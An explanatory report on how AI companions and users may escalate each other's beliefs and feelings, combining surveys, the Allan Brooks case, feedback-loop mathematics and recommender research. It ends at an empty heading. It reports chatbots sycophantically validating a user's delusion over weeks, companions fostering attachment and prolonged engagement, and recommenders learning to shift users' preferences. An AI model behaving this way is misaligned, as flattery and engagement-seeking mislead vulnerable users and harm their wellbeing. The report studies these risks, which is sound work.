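# Escalation between AI companions and their users under continuous personalization

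## What is a continuously personalizing AI companion, and what would escalation mean?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell products for this purpose, including Replika, Nomi and Character.AI, and many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. Both kinds run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It writes a reply by making that prediction repeatedly.

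Many companions also adapt to the individual. They pick up a user's name, worries, jokes and opinions and work them into later replies. Adaptation that continues during use is called continuous personalization. The person adapts too. Someone whose companion calls a hunch brilliant every evening may hold it more firmly and come back with a bolder version, which the companion then adapts to. The worry is that this loop could lead both sides to beliefs, feelings or habits that neither would have reached alone, though it could also settle, as most relationships do.

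### Who uses companions, and which ones

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the definition of use. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American companion users in May 2026 for the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University. They estimated that 27% of adult internet users were companion users, but they counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was entertainment, which two thirds of the group reported. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users.

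Most of these people use general chatbots. In the same survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Google's Gemini, compared with 8% for Character.AI. The pattern looks similar in Britain, where 31% of regular users in a December 2025 survey turned to language models for personal and emotional support, while only a small minority used companion apps, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026).

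AI companion use is common among young people, but the figures are harder to interpret. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried companions at least once (MediaPost, *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*). The organisation's newer census found that 65% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used AI in their free time (summarised in Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*). The census counts chatbots and companions together, so comparing it with the 2025 survey can't show whether companion use has risen or fallen.

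Character.AI, the best-known dedicated service, entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds". Former Google researchers founded it in 2021 as a place where users create characters and publish them for others to talk to, and in 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with them (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform.

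On December 2, Character.ai named a buyer for its consumer platform. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of more than $32 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which intends to keep the service running. The court has yet to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8. The buyer would receive adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, but not the accounts of under-18s.

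Personalization draws on those histories. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the auction before it took place, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat links to a user profile. In principle, a new owner could connect the same histories to a different model, and the user would then have a companion that kept its memories but behaved differently.

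### Where the adaptation happens

The simplest form of personalization happens within the current conversation. A language model retains nothing between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, up to some maximum length, so the next reply depends on both what the user has typed and what the model has already written. If the model called an idea revolutionary ten messages ago, that sentence is now part of the text it continues. The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* points out that every language model personalizes in this minimal sense. A new chat starts without any of this context, unless the product also has a memory.

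Stored memory carries material from one chat to the next. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common designs. The software either searches old dialogues for passages relevant to the new message and pastes them in front of it, or keeps a written summary of the user, called a profile, and pastes that in. Searching can fetch the wrong passage, and summaries lose detail. Both designs change only the text the model reads before it answers, not the model itself. Users also write some of this text. In the Elon survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customized its personality.

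The remaining place is the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any text. COPE is an attempt to keep adjusting such numbers for individual users. It gives each user an embedding, a small block of learned numbers that sits in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. After each round of exchanges, the system adjusts the embedding so that it better predicts the comments the user writes about replies. At the same time, it trains the model to predict the score that user would give and to write replies that score well. Users in the experiment rated only a quarter, half or three quarters of the replies, depending on the run, so the system used the model's predicted scores for the rest.

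The method works by its own measure. Cao and colleagues tested it on 256 user profiles from a public benchmark, with 51 training exchanges per profile. On a ten-point scale for complete and well-fitted answers, the unadapted model scored 2.36, a model with a written profile scored 3.57 to 3.69, and COPE scored 4.58 to 4.74. Adding a search through old dialogues raised COPE's score above 5. But the test used profiles instead of real people, and their preferences were fixed in the main experiment. The assistant could therefore adapt to its users but could not change them, which is the other half of the loop. COPE also penalizes the model for moving far from its original version, which acts as an anchor, a fixed reference that pulls the system back.

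The first two of these forms of adaptation are ordinary product features. The Future of Privacy Forum shows Meta AI adding details about a user to its memory unprompted, and OpenAI announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT would draw on past conversations as well as saved notes. Continual training of separate parameters for each user remains mainly a research topic. Companies do use conversations to train their shared models, but this adapts a product slowly and to its users as a whole. Studying escalation in today's companions therefore mostly means studying the text of the conversation and what the memory adds back to it.

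Companies have commercial reasons to make chatbots more personalized. Users ask for it, since a chatbot that remembers last week's problem is more useful than one they have to tell again. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers also recognise that personalization can bring longer sessions and more paying customers.

### Ratings, sycophancy and feedback

A language model trained only to predict text is not very good at conversation, so developers usually train it further on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its replies get high predicted ratings. Because people tend to like being agreed with, the ratings can reward agreement as well as helpfulness. The result is sycophancy, a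 tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. Stored memory may strengthen this tendency.

In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users reported that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 15% that it at times makes them feel less in touch with reality. These are users' impressions, not measurements of the chatbots' behaviour. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested models' replies in *INTIMA* by sending 368 emotionally charged messages to four models of that year. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries, whether through sycophancy, human-like talk of feelings or keeping the conversation going, though the models differed a good deal.

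Sycophancy matters to the loop because it creates positive feedback, in which a change comes back and adds to itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum grows into a howl. "Positive" here means that the change is reinforced, not that the result is good. A companion does this when it answers a shaky theory with enthusiasm. In negative feedback the change comes back reversed, as when a room warms up and the thermostat cuts the heating. A friend who asks "are you sure?" has this effect. Boredom, sleep and work also shrink a disturbance from one day to the next, which is known as damping. Positive feedback alone does not make a runaway loop, because each round may return less than the one before. Growth continues only if the feedback adds more than fades between rounds.

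### What counts as escalation

Escalation is a rise over time in which each side's rise adds to the other's. The strength of a belief can rise, as when the user moves from suspicion to certainty while the companion goes from calling the idea "interesting" to calling it "historic". Emotional or romantic intensity can rise, and so can the severity of the content, as when a role-play grows steadily more violent or talk of self-harm more detailed. Time spent can also rise, with the companion contributing whatever keeps the user there (27% of the Elon group felt that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking). These don't always rise together, since a person can spend longer every week discussing tomatoes without any belief or feeling becoming extreme.

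Kaffee and colleagues use "relationship escalation" more narrowly, to mean users moving from practical questions to emotional sharing, giving the AI a name, or calling it a friend. They drew this list of behaviours from 53 detailed accounts selected from 698 posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The list covers only the user's behaviour. Their benchmark tests whether a single AI reply invites closeness, but not how the user responds, so it captures only one part of a loop between user and AI.

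The Future of Privacy Forum comes closer to the two-sided idea. It suggests that users may bring their biases to a companion, which adopts the same outlook to suit them and then validates it, and the users' views harden. This mechanism is a hypothesis, and testing it means distinguishing it from several ordinary things that look much the same in a chat log.

Closeness that eventually levels off can look like escalation at first. New friends talk more and confide more each week for a while, and then the growth slows. During the first month, a healthy relationship and a runaway loop can show the same growth, so telling them apart requires a longer record. Gault reports that Gallup's respondents in most countries gave their AI companionship a middling rating, which does not suggest widespread runaway attachment. But a one-off survey that averages everyone's answers would miss a small group whose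 attachment was still growing.

A companion can also pressure users by following a fixed script. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions companions that express sadness when a user has not confided in them for some time. If a timer triggers the message, the user may well grow more attached and may be harmed, but the companion has not escalated in response to that user, because it would have behaved the same way towards anyone who stayed silent that long. The distinction matters in practice because fixing a bad script means rewriting it, and limiting how far the companion adapts would not help.

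Escalation is hardest to distinguish from an illness or crisis that would have run the same course anyway. A person entering a manic episode sleeps less, talks more and has grander ideas, whoever is listening. A companion that mirrors its user will then sound grander too, so the log will show both sides escalating even though only the user influenced the companion. Loneliness poses a milder version of this problem. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers could not determine whether loneliness led to the AI use, the AI use led to loneliness, or something else led to both.

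All of these produce drift, meaning distance from the starting point, whatever the cause. Showing escalation also requires evidence that the user would have risen less if the companion had not followed, and that the companion would have risen less if the user had stayed calm.

### The case of Allan Brooks

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported the best-documented example in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (*The New York Times*, August 2025). In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over 21 days and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the internet's encryption and power fantastic inventions. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing this when he described his theory afresh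 to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true close to zero.

The reporters, who had the whole transcript, gave parts of it to Gemini and Anthropic's Claude and had them continue the conversation. Both responded much as ChatGPT had. So a model from the same family as one that had dismissed the theory without this context went along with it after reading the earlier exchanges. This suggests that the escalation can come from the conversation itself, without any special training for Brooks.

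Brooks's case does not show that the loop caused his delusion. He had no history of mental illness, but Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats for the newspaper, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered his cannabis use at the time significant. Nobody can rerun those three weeks with a more sceptical chatbot. The test with other models shows only how the companion's replies might have differed, since Brooks's messages were already recorded and could not change in response. His story reached a newspaper because it went so far, so it is a poor guide to how often such conversations start and then fade unnoticed.

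## When does mutual influence run away, and when does it settle?

A simple model of two sides that respond to each other shows which combinations of influence and forgetting make a little excitement die out and which make it grow, though it won't explain Allan Brooks's case.

### Two variables and four numbers

Let u stand for the intensity of the user's messages and m for the intensity of the companion's replies. Intensity could mean certainty about a theory, romantic warmth or the severity of a role-play. Zero is the ordinary level, so both variables measure how far the conversation has risen above it. From one turn to the next, they change like this:

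u(next) = a·u + b·m

m(next) = c·m + d·u

The carry-over numbers, a for the user and c for the companion, are the share of each side's current intensity that persists from one turn to the next without a new push. If a is 0.8, an excited user left alone keeps 80% of the excitement after one turn and 64% after two. The gain b is how strongly the companion's intensity moves the user, and the gain d is how strongly the user's intensity moves the companion. None of the four numbers is negative. The companion's carry-over depends on how much of its earlier tone remains in the conversation or in stored memory. Its gain depends on how readily it matches the user, so sycophancy would raise d.

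Suppose the companion becomes one unit more intense and stays there. The user rises by b in the first turn. In the second, the user keeps a·b of that and gains another b, and so on, so the total approaches b(1 + a + a² + …), which equals b/(1−a) as long as a is below 1. In the same way, a lasting one-unit rise in the user eventually lifts the companion by d/(1−c). One trip round the loop therefore multiplies a lasting rise by b·d / ((1−a)(1−c)). If that number is below 1, each trip returns less than went in. Disturbances therefore die out exactly when a and c are both below 1 and

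(1−a)(1−c) > b·d.

The left side measures forgetting and the right side measures mutual influence.

A more formal derivation also gives the speed. Look for a pattern in which both sides change by the same factor, λ, every turn. Substituting λu and λm for the next values gives (λ−a)u = b·m and (λ−c)m = d·u. Multiplying these together and cancelling u·m leaves

(λ−a)(λ−c) = b·d.

When λ is greater than both a and c, the left side increases steadily from zero as λ grows, so exactly one λ in that range solves the equation. This λ is the growth factor. It is below 1 exactly when the left side exceeds b·d at λ = 1, which is the condition above. The equation's second solution is smaller in size, and its contribution soon becomes negligible. If either gain is zero, there is no loop, and any disturbance fades as long as a and c are below 1.

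### A worked example

For example, if a = 0.8, b = 0.2, c = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the forgetting product is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the influence product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the loop settles. The growth factor is about 0.956, so after the first few turns, whatever remains of a push halves about every 15 turns. Without mutual influence, the user would lose half of it in about three turns and the companion in about two, so mutual influence makes excitement last longer even in a loop that settles.

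If c rises to 0.85, as it might if lasting memory carried the companion's enthusiasm from yesterday's chat into today's, the forgetting product drops to 0.03, below 0.04. The growth factor becomes about 1.027, so a push doubles about every 26 turns. Neither gain has changed, so the companion is no more flattering than before and the user no more suggestible. Without the user's influence, the companion would still lose half its intensity in just over four turns.

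The table follows both versions from the same start, with the user one unit above normal and the companion calm.

| Turn | User, c = 0.7 | Companion, c = 0.7 | User, c = 0.85 | Companion, c = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.11 | 2.39 |

The two users are almost indistinguishable after three turns. In the version that settles, the companion grows more intense for five turns before it calms down. In the runaway version, the user calms down for six turns and doesn't return to the original level until turn 32. Someone reading only a short log could therefore mistake either version for the other.

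Memory has this effect in this model when it adds to the companion's response to the present message instead of diluting it. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) studies a loop of the same form across a whole society, where errors spread between people and an AI system retrains on what they circulate. Errors there also die out exactly when the growth factor is below 1. But the AI takes a weighted average of its old state and society's present one, so a higher carry-over means a lower gain, and the AI's carry-over does not affect whether the loop is stable. The same would happen here if raising c from 0.7 to 0.85 also halved d to 0.1. The growth factor would be about 0.969, and the loop would still settle, but more slowly.

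### Ceilings, thresholds, noise and outside pushes

In the equations, a runaway loop can grow forever, but people and language have limits. A companion that has already called a theory historic has few stronger words left, and the user has only 24 hours in a day. As intensity rises, the response flattens, which is called saturation, and the gain falls until growth stops. An unstable loop then settles at a high level. This limits the damage, but that level may still be ruinous.

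The response may also be flat at the bottom, if the companion ignores mild excitement but matches strong excitement. In this example, a, b and c are the same as in the first, but a curve replaces d·u. The companion doesn't respond until the user reaches 1. It then adds 0.6 for each further unit until the user reaches 3, and beyond that it always adds 1.2. The pair now has two stable resting states, with both sides at 0 or both at 4, and a tipping point with both at 2. If the companion starts calm, a user who arrives at 2.9 eventually returns to 0, while one who arrives at 3.1 ends up at 4.

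Two similar people could therefore end up at very different levels of escalation with the same companion. Removing whatever started the escalation also isn't enough to reverse it, because something has to push the user and companion back below the threshold. Brooks's belief collapsed after one outside check, which is consistent with this explanation, but a single case is consistent with many other explanations too.

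Noise means random disturbances from everyday life, such as a bad night's sleep or a striking coincidence. In a loop that settles, the effect of each disturbance fades, but new ones arrive before it is gone. With the first set of numbers, random disturbances to the user produce swings about 1.4 times as wide as they would without the companion. With c at 0.79, just inside the stable range, the swings are more than three times as wide. Where there are two resting states, a series of small disturbances can move the pair past the threshold, even if no single one would.

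A constant outside push, such as grief or a developing illness, adds a fixed amount to the user's equation every turn. This leaves the stability condition unchanged but moves the resting level. With a push of 0.1 per turn, the user alone would settle at 0.5. With the companion from the first example, the user would settle at 1.5, and with c at 0.79, the user would settle at 10.5. A loop can therefore do serious harm without running away. Both the illness and the companion can be causes, because a stable loop can multiply a problem that began elsewhere.

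### Boasting, arms races and marriages

In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, a collection of essays from the 1930s onwards, the anthropologist Bateson (1972) describes such loops as schismogenesis, a process in which two people or groups drive each other into ever more exaggerated behaviour. In the symmetrical kind, both sides do the same thing, such as boasting. In the complementary kind, they do different things that fit together. For example, one side's assertiveness encourages the other's submission, which encourages more assertiveness. Bateson's other complementary examples include display met by admiration, and care met by expressions of weakness.

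Companion conversations could be symmetrical, as when both sides make ever warmer declarations of love, or complementary, as when the user puts forward a grand theory and the companion admires it. The equations cover both, because u and m needn't measure the same behaviour. Anyone looking for escalation in a log would have to check for both forms, since a companion that never makes a grand claim may still admire the user's claims more each day.

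Bateson thought that small departures from the pattern could steady a relationship. His example is a squire who plays cricket with the villagers once a year, which may ease the strain of their unequal positions far more than such a brief event would suggest. In 1936 he suggested that falling in love would follow an exponential curve if it ran smoothly, but he later expected such curves to reach a climax and then fall. He described Balinese mothers who stirred up a child's excitement and let their attention wander just as it neared its peak, and he concluded that upbringing can weaken the tendency to escalate. This one observer's reading of a culture makes it plausible that gains can change, but gives no way to estimate them.

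The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled arms races with equations in which each country's armaments grow in response to the other side's, shrink because of fatigue and expense, and receive a constant push from grievances. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the condition for a stable balance: the product of the two fatigue coefficients must exceed the product of the two "defense coefficients". This is the continuous-time version of the condition above, with the fatigue coefficients in place of 1−a and 1−c.

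Richardson applied the equations to the defence budgets of two opposing alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the excess over about £195 million roughly doubled every year, as it would in an unstable loop. Richardson interpreted the £195 million as the amount of arms spending that goodwill between the alliances could just offset. Below that level, spending would have fallen. So even linear equations can produce a threshold if a constant calming influence acts on an unstable loop.

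The fit is impressive, but it rests on only four data points, each a combined total for both alliances. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that exponential growth could equally come from processes inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third. Later researchers found only limited evidence of stable equations of this type in military data. India and Pakistan looked like a good case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seemed to break down around the time both became nuclear powers. In chat logs, too, it is hard to tell whether escalation comes from mutual influence or from other causes.

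One variant of Richardson's model applies directly to companions that mirror their users. In it, each side responds only to the gap between itself and the other. The lecture notes show that this system always settles if there is some fatigue, however strong the rivalry, because each side can catch up with the other but never overtake it. In the two-variable model, with both sides measured on the same scale, a runaway loop likewise requires at least one side whose long-run response is larger than what it receives. In the worked example, the user's long-run response is exactly 1, and the added memory raises the companion's from 0.67 to 1.33. If a companion only matched its user, excitement could last a long time, but it would run away only if the user responded with more than they received.

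*Mathematics of marital conflict*, by Cook, Tyson, the psychologist John Gottman and colleagues, applies the equations to conversations between spouses. It models how positive or negative each partner is from one turn to the next. Each person has a set point, the mood they would return to without the other's influence, and an emotional inertia, which corresponds to carry-over. An influence function replaces the constant gain. It can bend or jump, so that negativity has a stronger effect than warmth, or has no effect until it passes some level. A couple can then have several resting states, and which one they reach may depend on how the conversation starts.

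Gottman and colleagues later added two corrective terms, repair and damping. Repair makes the conversation more positive when negativity passes a threshold, and damping makes it less positive when positivity does. Repair is important in the Gottmans' clinical work, where success means that a couple can leave a negative exchange early, according to PESI UK's *The Gottmans' Call to Make Couples Therapy More Effective*. For a companion that flatters, damping is probably more important, because most people would notice if the companion failed to repair a quarrel but might not notice if it failed to limit mutual enthusiasm.

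### Is a linear model too crude for people?

The two-variable model is linear, meaning that twice the push always gets twice the response. Murray (1993), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Marital Interaction*, objects that most real systems are highly nonlinear. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, calls the treatment of groups by such equations a caricature, and defends it partly because large groups behave more regularly than individuals. That defence isn't available for one person and one companion. Smith quotes Richardson as writing elsewhere that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so a user who does stop to think changes the numbers in the model.

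Data on couples give the objection some support. Sels, Ceulemans and colleagues (2016), in *Emotional Interdependence and Well-Being in Close Relationships*, asked both partners in 50 couples about their feelings ten times a day for a week. They fitted a separate linear model to each couple, predicting each partner's feelings from both partners' feelings at the previous prompt. In 64% of couples, they found no strong sign that either partner's feelings followed the other's. Of the 18 couples that did show such a sign, only two had influence in both directions, which a loop requires. The prompts came more than an hour apart on average, so the method would miss influence that comes and goes within a conversation. Still, closeness alone evidently doesn't guarantee a strong loop.

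Gains are not fixed traits either. *Variation in emotion dynamics over time is associated with future relationship outcomes* cites studies in which the strength of partners' influence varies with the couple, the situation and the emotion. A little evidence suggests that gains can be stable. In *Applying affect coding and dynamical systems mathematical modeling*, Cipriano, Peluso and colleagues (2025) fitted Gottman-type equations to six filmed sessions between an expert therapist and a client with a substance problem. The model's parameters stayed stable even though the client's emotional expression fluctuated a lot. But the study covered only one pair, and the therapist was trained to stay steady.

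The objection does apply to the model's timings. There is no reason to expect a real conversation to double in intensity every 26 turns, and researchers would have to estimate a, b, c and d from chat logs. The stability condition is less affected. A smooth curve is almost straight near a resting state, so the condition still determines whether a small push grows, with the slopes of the curves there as the gains. Bos and Bosi likewise justify their linear equations as an approximation for beliefs close to the truth.

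Suppose that neither side ever keeps or adds more than some fixed a, b, c and d would allow. If those limits satisfy the condition, every disturbance dies out, however large, even when the numbers change from turn to turn, because the real loop never exceeds a linear one that is shrinking. Faster forgetting can still offset stronger influence, so a designer could stabilise a loop by making the companion less responsive or by letting its earlier tone fade faster. Cutting influence in one direction would break the loop.

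However, a test that used only mild messages would find a stable loop in the threshold example and miss the second resting state, because the companion doesn't respond to mild excitement at all. Testing only the user and companion can also miss the influence of other people. As Smith notes, three countries can have an unstable arms race even when every pair among them is stable. If three parties each have a carry-over of 0.7 and a gain of 0.2 towards each of the others, any two of them alone have a growth factor of 0.9 and settle, but all three together have a growth factor of 1.1 and run away. The third party could be a friend who also believes the theory, or an online forum where the user posts the companion's replies.

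## What do models of recommender systems say about runaway loops?

Two equations can show what conditions a runaway loop requires, but not whether an adapting system would create them by itself. Researchers were already studying this question before ChatGPT existed, using recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products each person sees. A recommender picks from existing items instead of writing replies, which makes the loop easier to analyse.

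A typical recommender estimates how likely the user is to click on each item and shows the items with the highest estimates. It then uses the clicks to correct its estimates. But it gets clicks only on what it has shown, so someone who has never clicked on a film about sailing may never have been shown one. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias. The recommender may also change the tastes it measures. If a few cookery videos make the user keener on cookery, the next clicks reflect a taste that the recommender helped to create, and its records don't distinguish that taste from one the user always had.

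### How interests degenerate

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) developed the analysis that several later studies start from. In its model, a number μ represents the user's interest in each item, positive for liking and negative for disliking. Each time an item appears, the user clicks or doesn't, and either response may change their interest. The drift D(t) is the distance between the user's interests at step t and their original interests, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes for each item.

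Interests degenerate if the drift D(t) has no upper limit. In weak degeneracy, the drift passes every bound at some point but may fall back (lim sup D(t) = ∞). In strong degeneracy, it eventually stays beyond every bound (lim D(t) = ∞). Both definitions require this to happen with probability 1. The results also apply if interest is measured on a scale with ends, where degenerating means getting ever closer to one of them.

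Jiang and colleagues split the loop into an "echo chamber", which is the user's reaction to seeing the same thing repeatedly, and a "filter bubble", which is the recommender's narrowing selection. To study the echo chamber alone, they assume that the recommender shows one item forever. Δ is the change in the user's interest each time the item appears.

Their first theorem assumes that the interest always has some chance of rising, P(Δ > 0) > 0, when it is at or above some level m, and some chance of falling, P(Δ < 0) > 0, when it is at or below m. Given a technical condition that rules out sudden jumps in these chances, the interest degenerates weakly. A long enough run of outward steps would carry it out of any finite range, and such a run, however unlikely, will eventually happen if the item keeps appearing.

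The second theorem also assumes that no step exceeds some fixed size and that μ tends to move outward, with an average step above some positive number ε when μ is high enough and below −ε when μ is low enough. Then μ goes to +∞ or −∞, which is strong degeneracy.

Only the second theorem describes a runaway loop. The first also covers some interests that correct themselves. For example, an interest might lose a tenth of its value at each step and also get a random push from a normal distribution. The first theorem applies because very large pushes are always possible, yet this interest would be more than six standard deviations from zero in only about one step in 500 million. The second theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it starts with interests that tend to move outward. It adds that random ups and downs can't hold them back.

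Jiang and colleagues also give a version without randomness, μ(next) = (1 + k)μ + a constant, where 1 + k acts as the carry-over. The interest settles if k is between −2 and 0, and grows exponentially if k is positive. One can't tell from the mathematics which case describes a real person's interest in a real item.

### How the recommender changes the speed

If some interests run away, the recommender's choices affect how fast. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items for 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The user's interest in each item, μ, started at a random value between −1 and 1. At each step the recommender showed five items, and the user clicked on each with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 99% at 5. Clicking on an item added δ to the user's interest in it, and not clicking subtracted δ. Each item had a fixed δ,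 drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

They compared five algorithms, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest.

| Algorithm | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest δ, which it knows exactly |
| Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest guessed click rates, drawn at random from the range that past clicks make plausible |
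| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Any it has never shown, then those with the highest click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items |
| Random | Any five |

Every algorithm except random choice quickly narrowed its selection to the five most strongly reinforced items. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, interest runs to an extreme only for items with a positive δ, although they state that it must do so for every item. For items with a negative δ, about half of the total, a click lowers interest and the lack of a click raises it, so interest hovers around zero. The user therefore had both stable and unstable interests, and the recommenders that followed clicks ended up recommending items that matched the unstable ones.

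Accuracy speeds up degeneration because a recommender that knows the user's interests exactly keeps showing what the user is most likely to click on, and if the interest is self-reinforcing, each click raises it further. But the Oracle can get stuck on five items that started high and grow slowly. When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to its estimates, degeneration sped up because the errors led it to show faster-growing items. Larger errors slowed degeneration by spreading the choices over more items. Exploration, which means showing items that don't have the best scores, can therefore slow degeneration or speed it up. Even random choice shows each of 100 items about 250 times in 5,000 steps, which is enough to change an interest, though far less than showing the item at every step.

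No algorithm can avoid repetition forever with a fixed pool of items, but if the pool grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, the recommender can limit how often the user sees any one item. Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps, letting the pool grow from 100 items to 600 in one version and to 50,100 in another. The smaller increase was enough to stop degeneration under random choice and almost enough under UCB, where drift still rose slowly. Thompson sampling needed the larger increase. Interests degenerated under both oracles in every version, because these algorithms keep returning to whatever ranks highest instead of showing the new items.

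### Noise, lost interest and similar items

People are less regular than these simulated users. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (2021), Khritankov and Pilkevich examined whether irregular behaviour would stop the loop. They kept the click rule but made every δ positive, so all interests reinforced themselves. Adding random noise to the interests slowed their growth but did not stop it, as long as the noise was limited in size and pushed interests up as much as down.

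Losing interest did stop it. In another version, the user has a probability q of a "restart" at each step, which keeps a share s of the current interest and replaces the rest with the starting value. If the average δ is 0.005, the expected rise in interest stays below

0.005 × (1/((1−s)q) − 1).

With a complete restart every 100 steps on average, this is about 0.5. The limit held for all four algorithms that Khritankov and Pilkevich simulated. The noise leaves the average carry-over at 1, whereas restarts reduce it to 1 − (1−s)q. A click can add only a small fixed amount, but a restart removes a share of what has built up, so the losses grow with the build-up until they offset the gains. Boredom, satisfied curiosity or a new hobby could all act as restarts.

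Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticise Jiang and colleagues for treating items as unrelated, so the recommender learns nothing about one pasta video from a click on another. They also object that in that theory the recommender shows every item infinitely often instead of choosing which to show. Their own model uses matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. The recommender scores an item for a user by multiplying the matching numbers in their two lists and adding up the results. A click on one item therefore also changes the scores of all similar items.

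In this model, the user likes high-scoring items slightly more than the recommender predicts, and low-scoring items slightly less. The recommender adjusts its estimates to match, the user's preferences again go slightly beyond them, and the cycle repeats. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the estimates and the preferences never settle into a stable match, because the estimated preferences grow stronger on average at every step. The proof does not establish how fast this happens. In simulations, preferences grew fastest in the most suggestible users, and recommenders that concentrated on the top-scoring items narrowed their selection sooner.

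Similarity also lets a recommender find rare material. In one simulation of 100,000 items, between 0.1% and 1% belonged to a "problematic" type that suited the user's initial tastes. The user's chance of seeing these items kept rising however rare they were, because ordinary items with similar features led the recommender to them. This weakens the case for a growing pool. The pool would have to gain new kinds of content as well as more items, because a thousand new videos on the same conspiracy theory are more of the same to someone interested in that theory.

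Kalimeris and colleagues found that a recommender slowed the amplification when it made smaller and smaller corrections to its estimates. They could not change Facebook's recommender in this way, so they tried a simpler measure on users who saw borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, Facebook cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for three weeks. They saw fewer of the videos than a similar control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Reducing exposure therefore need not lower engagement, at least over three weeks. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone's preferences had been growing stronger.

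### An incentive to make users predictable

In these models, the recommender changes the user as a side effect of optimizing for clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how training could favour such changes. If developers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, someone who clicks only on football is easier to predict than someone with varied tastes.

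An ordinary learner usually doesn't learn to make its users more predictable, because it gets credit for each prediction separately and the benefit of changing the user comes later. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden, and found that another layer of training can reveal it. One such layer is population-based training, in which developers train many copies at once, regularly replace the worst performers with copies of the best, and slightly alter the new copies' settings. A copy that has made its users more predictable will score better at the next comparison, so it is more likely to be kept.

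Krueger and colleagues tested this on an artificial news site where seeing a type of article always raised the user's interest in it. Users whose interests the site didn't serve came back less often. Over 20 runs, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training also changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. The site's design guaranteed that interests would shift, so the result shows only that the training method can make the shift larger. Part of the change came from some types of user leaving, which can make an audience more extreme without anyone changing their mind.

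Krueger and colleagues tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in two simpler tests but not on the news site. Making a system short-sighted is not enough either, because it can still shift users' preferences in undesirable ways, according to *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). The paper proposes a penalty on such shifts.

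### Is the runaway loop built into the models?

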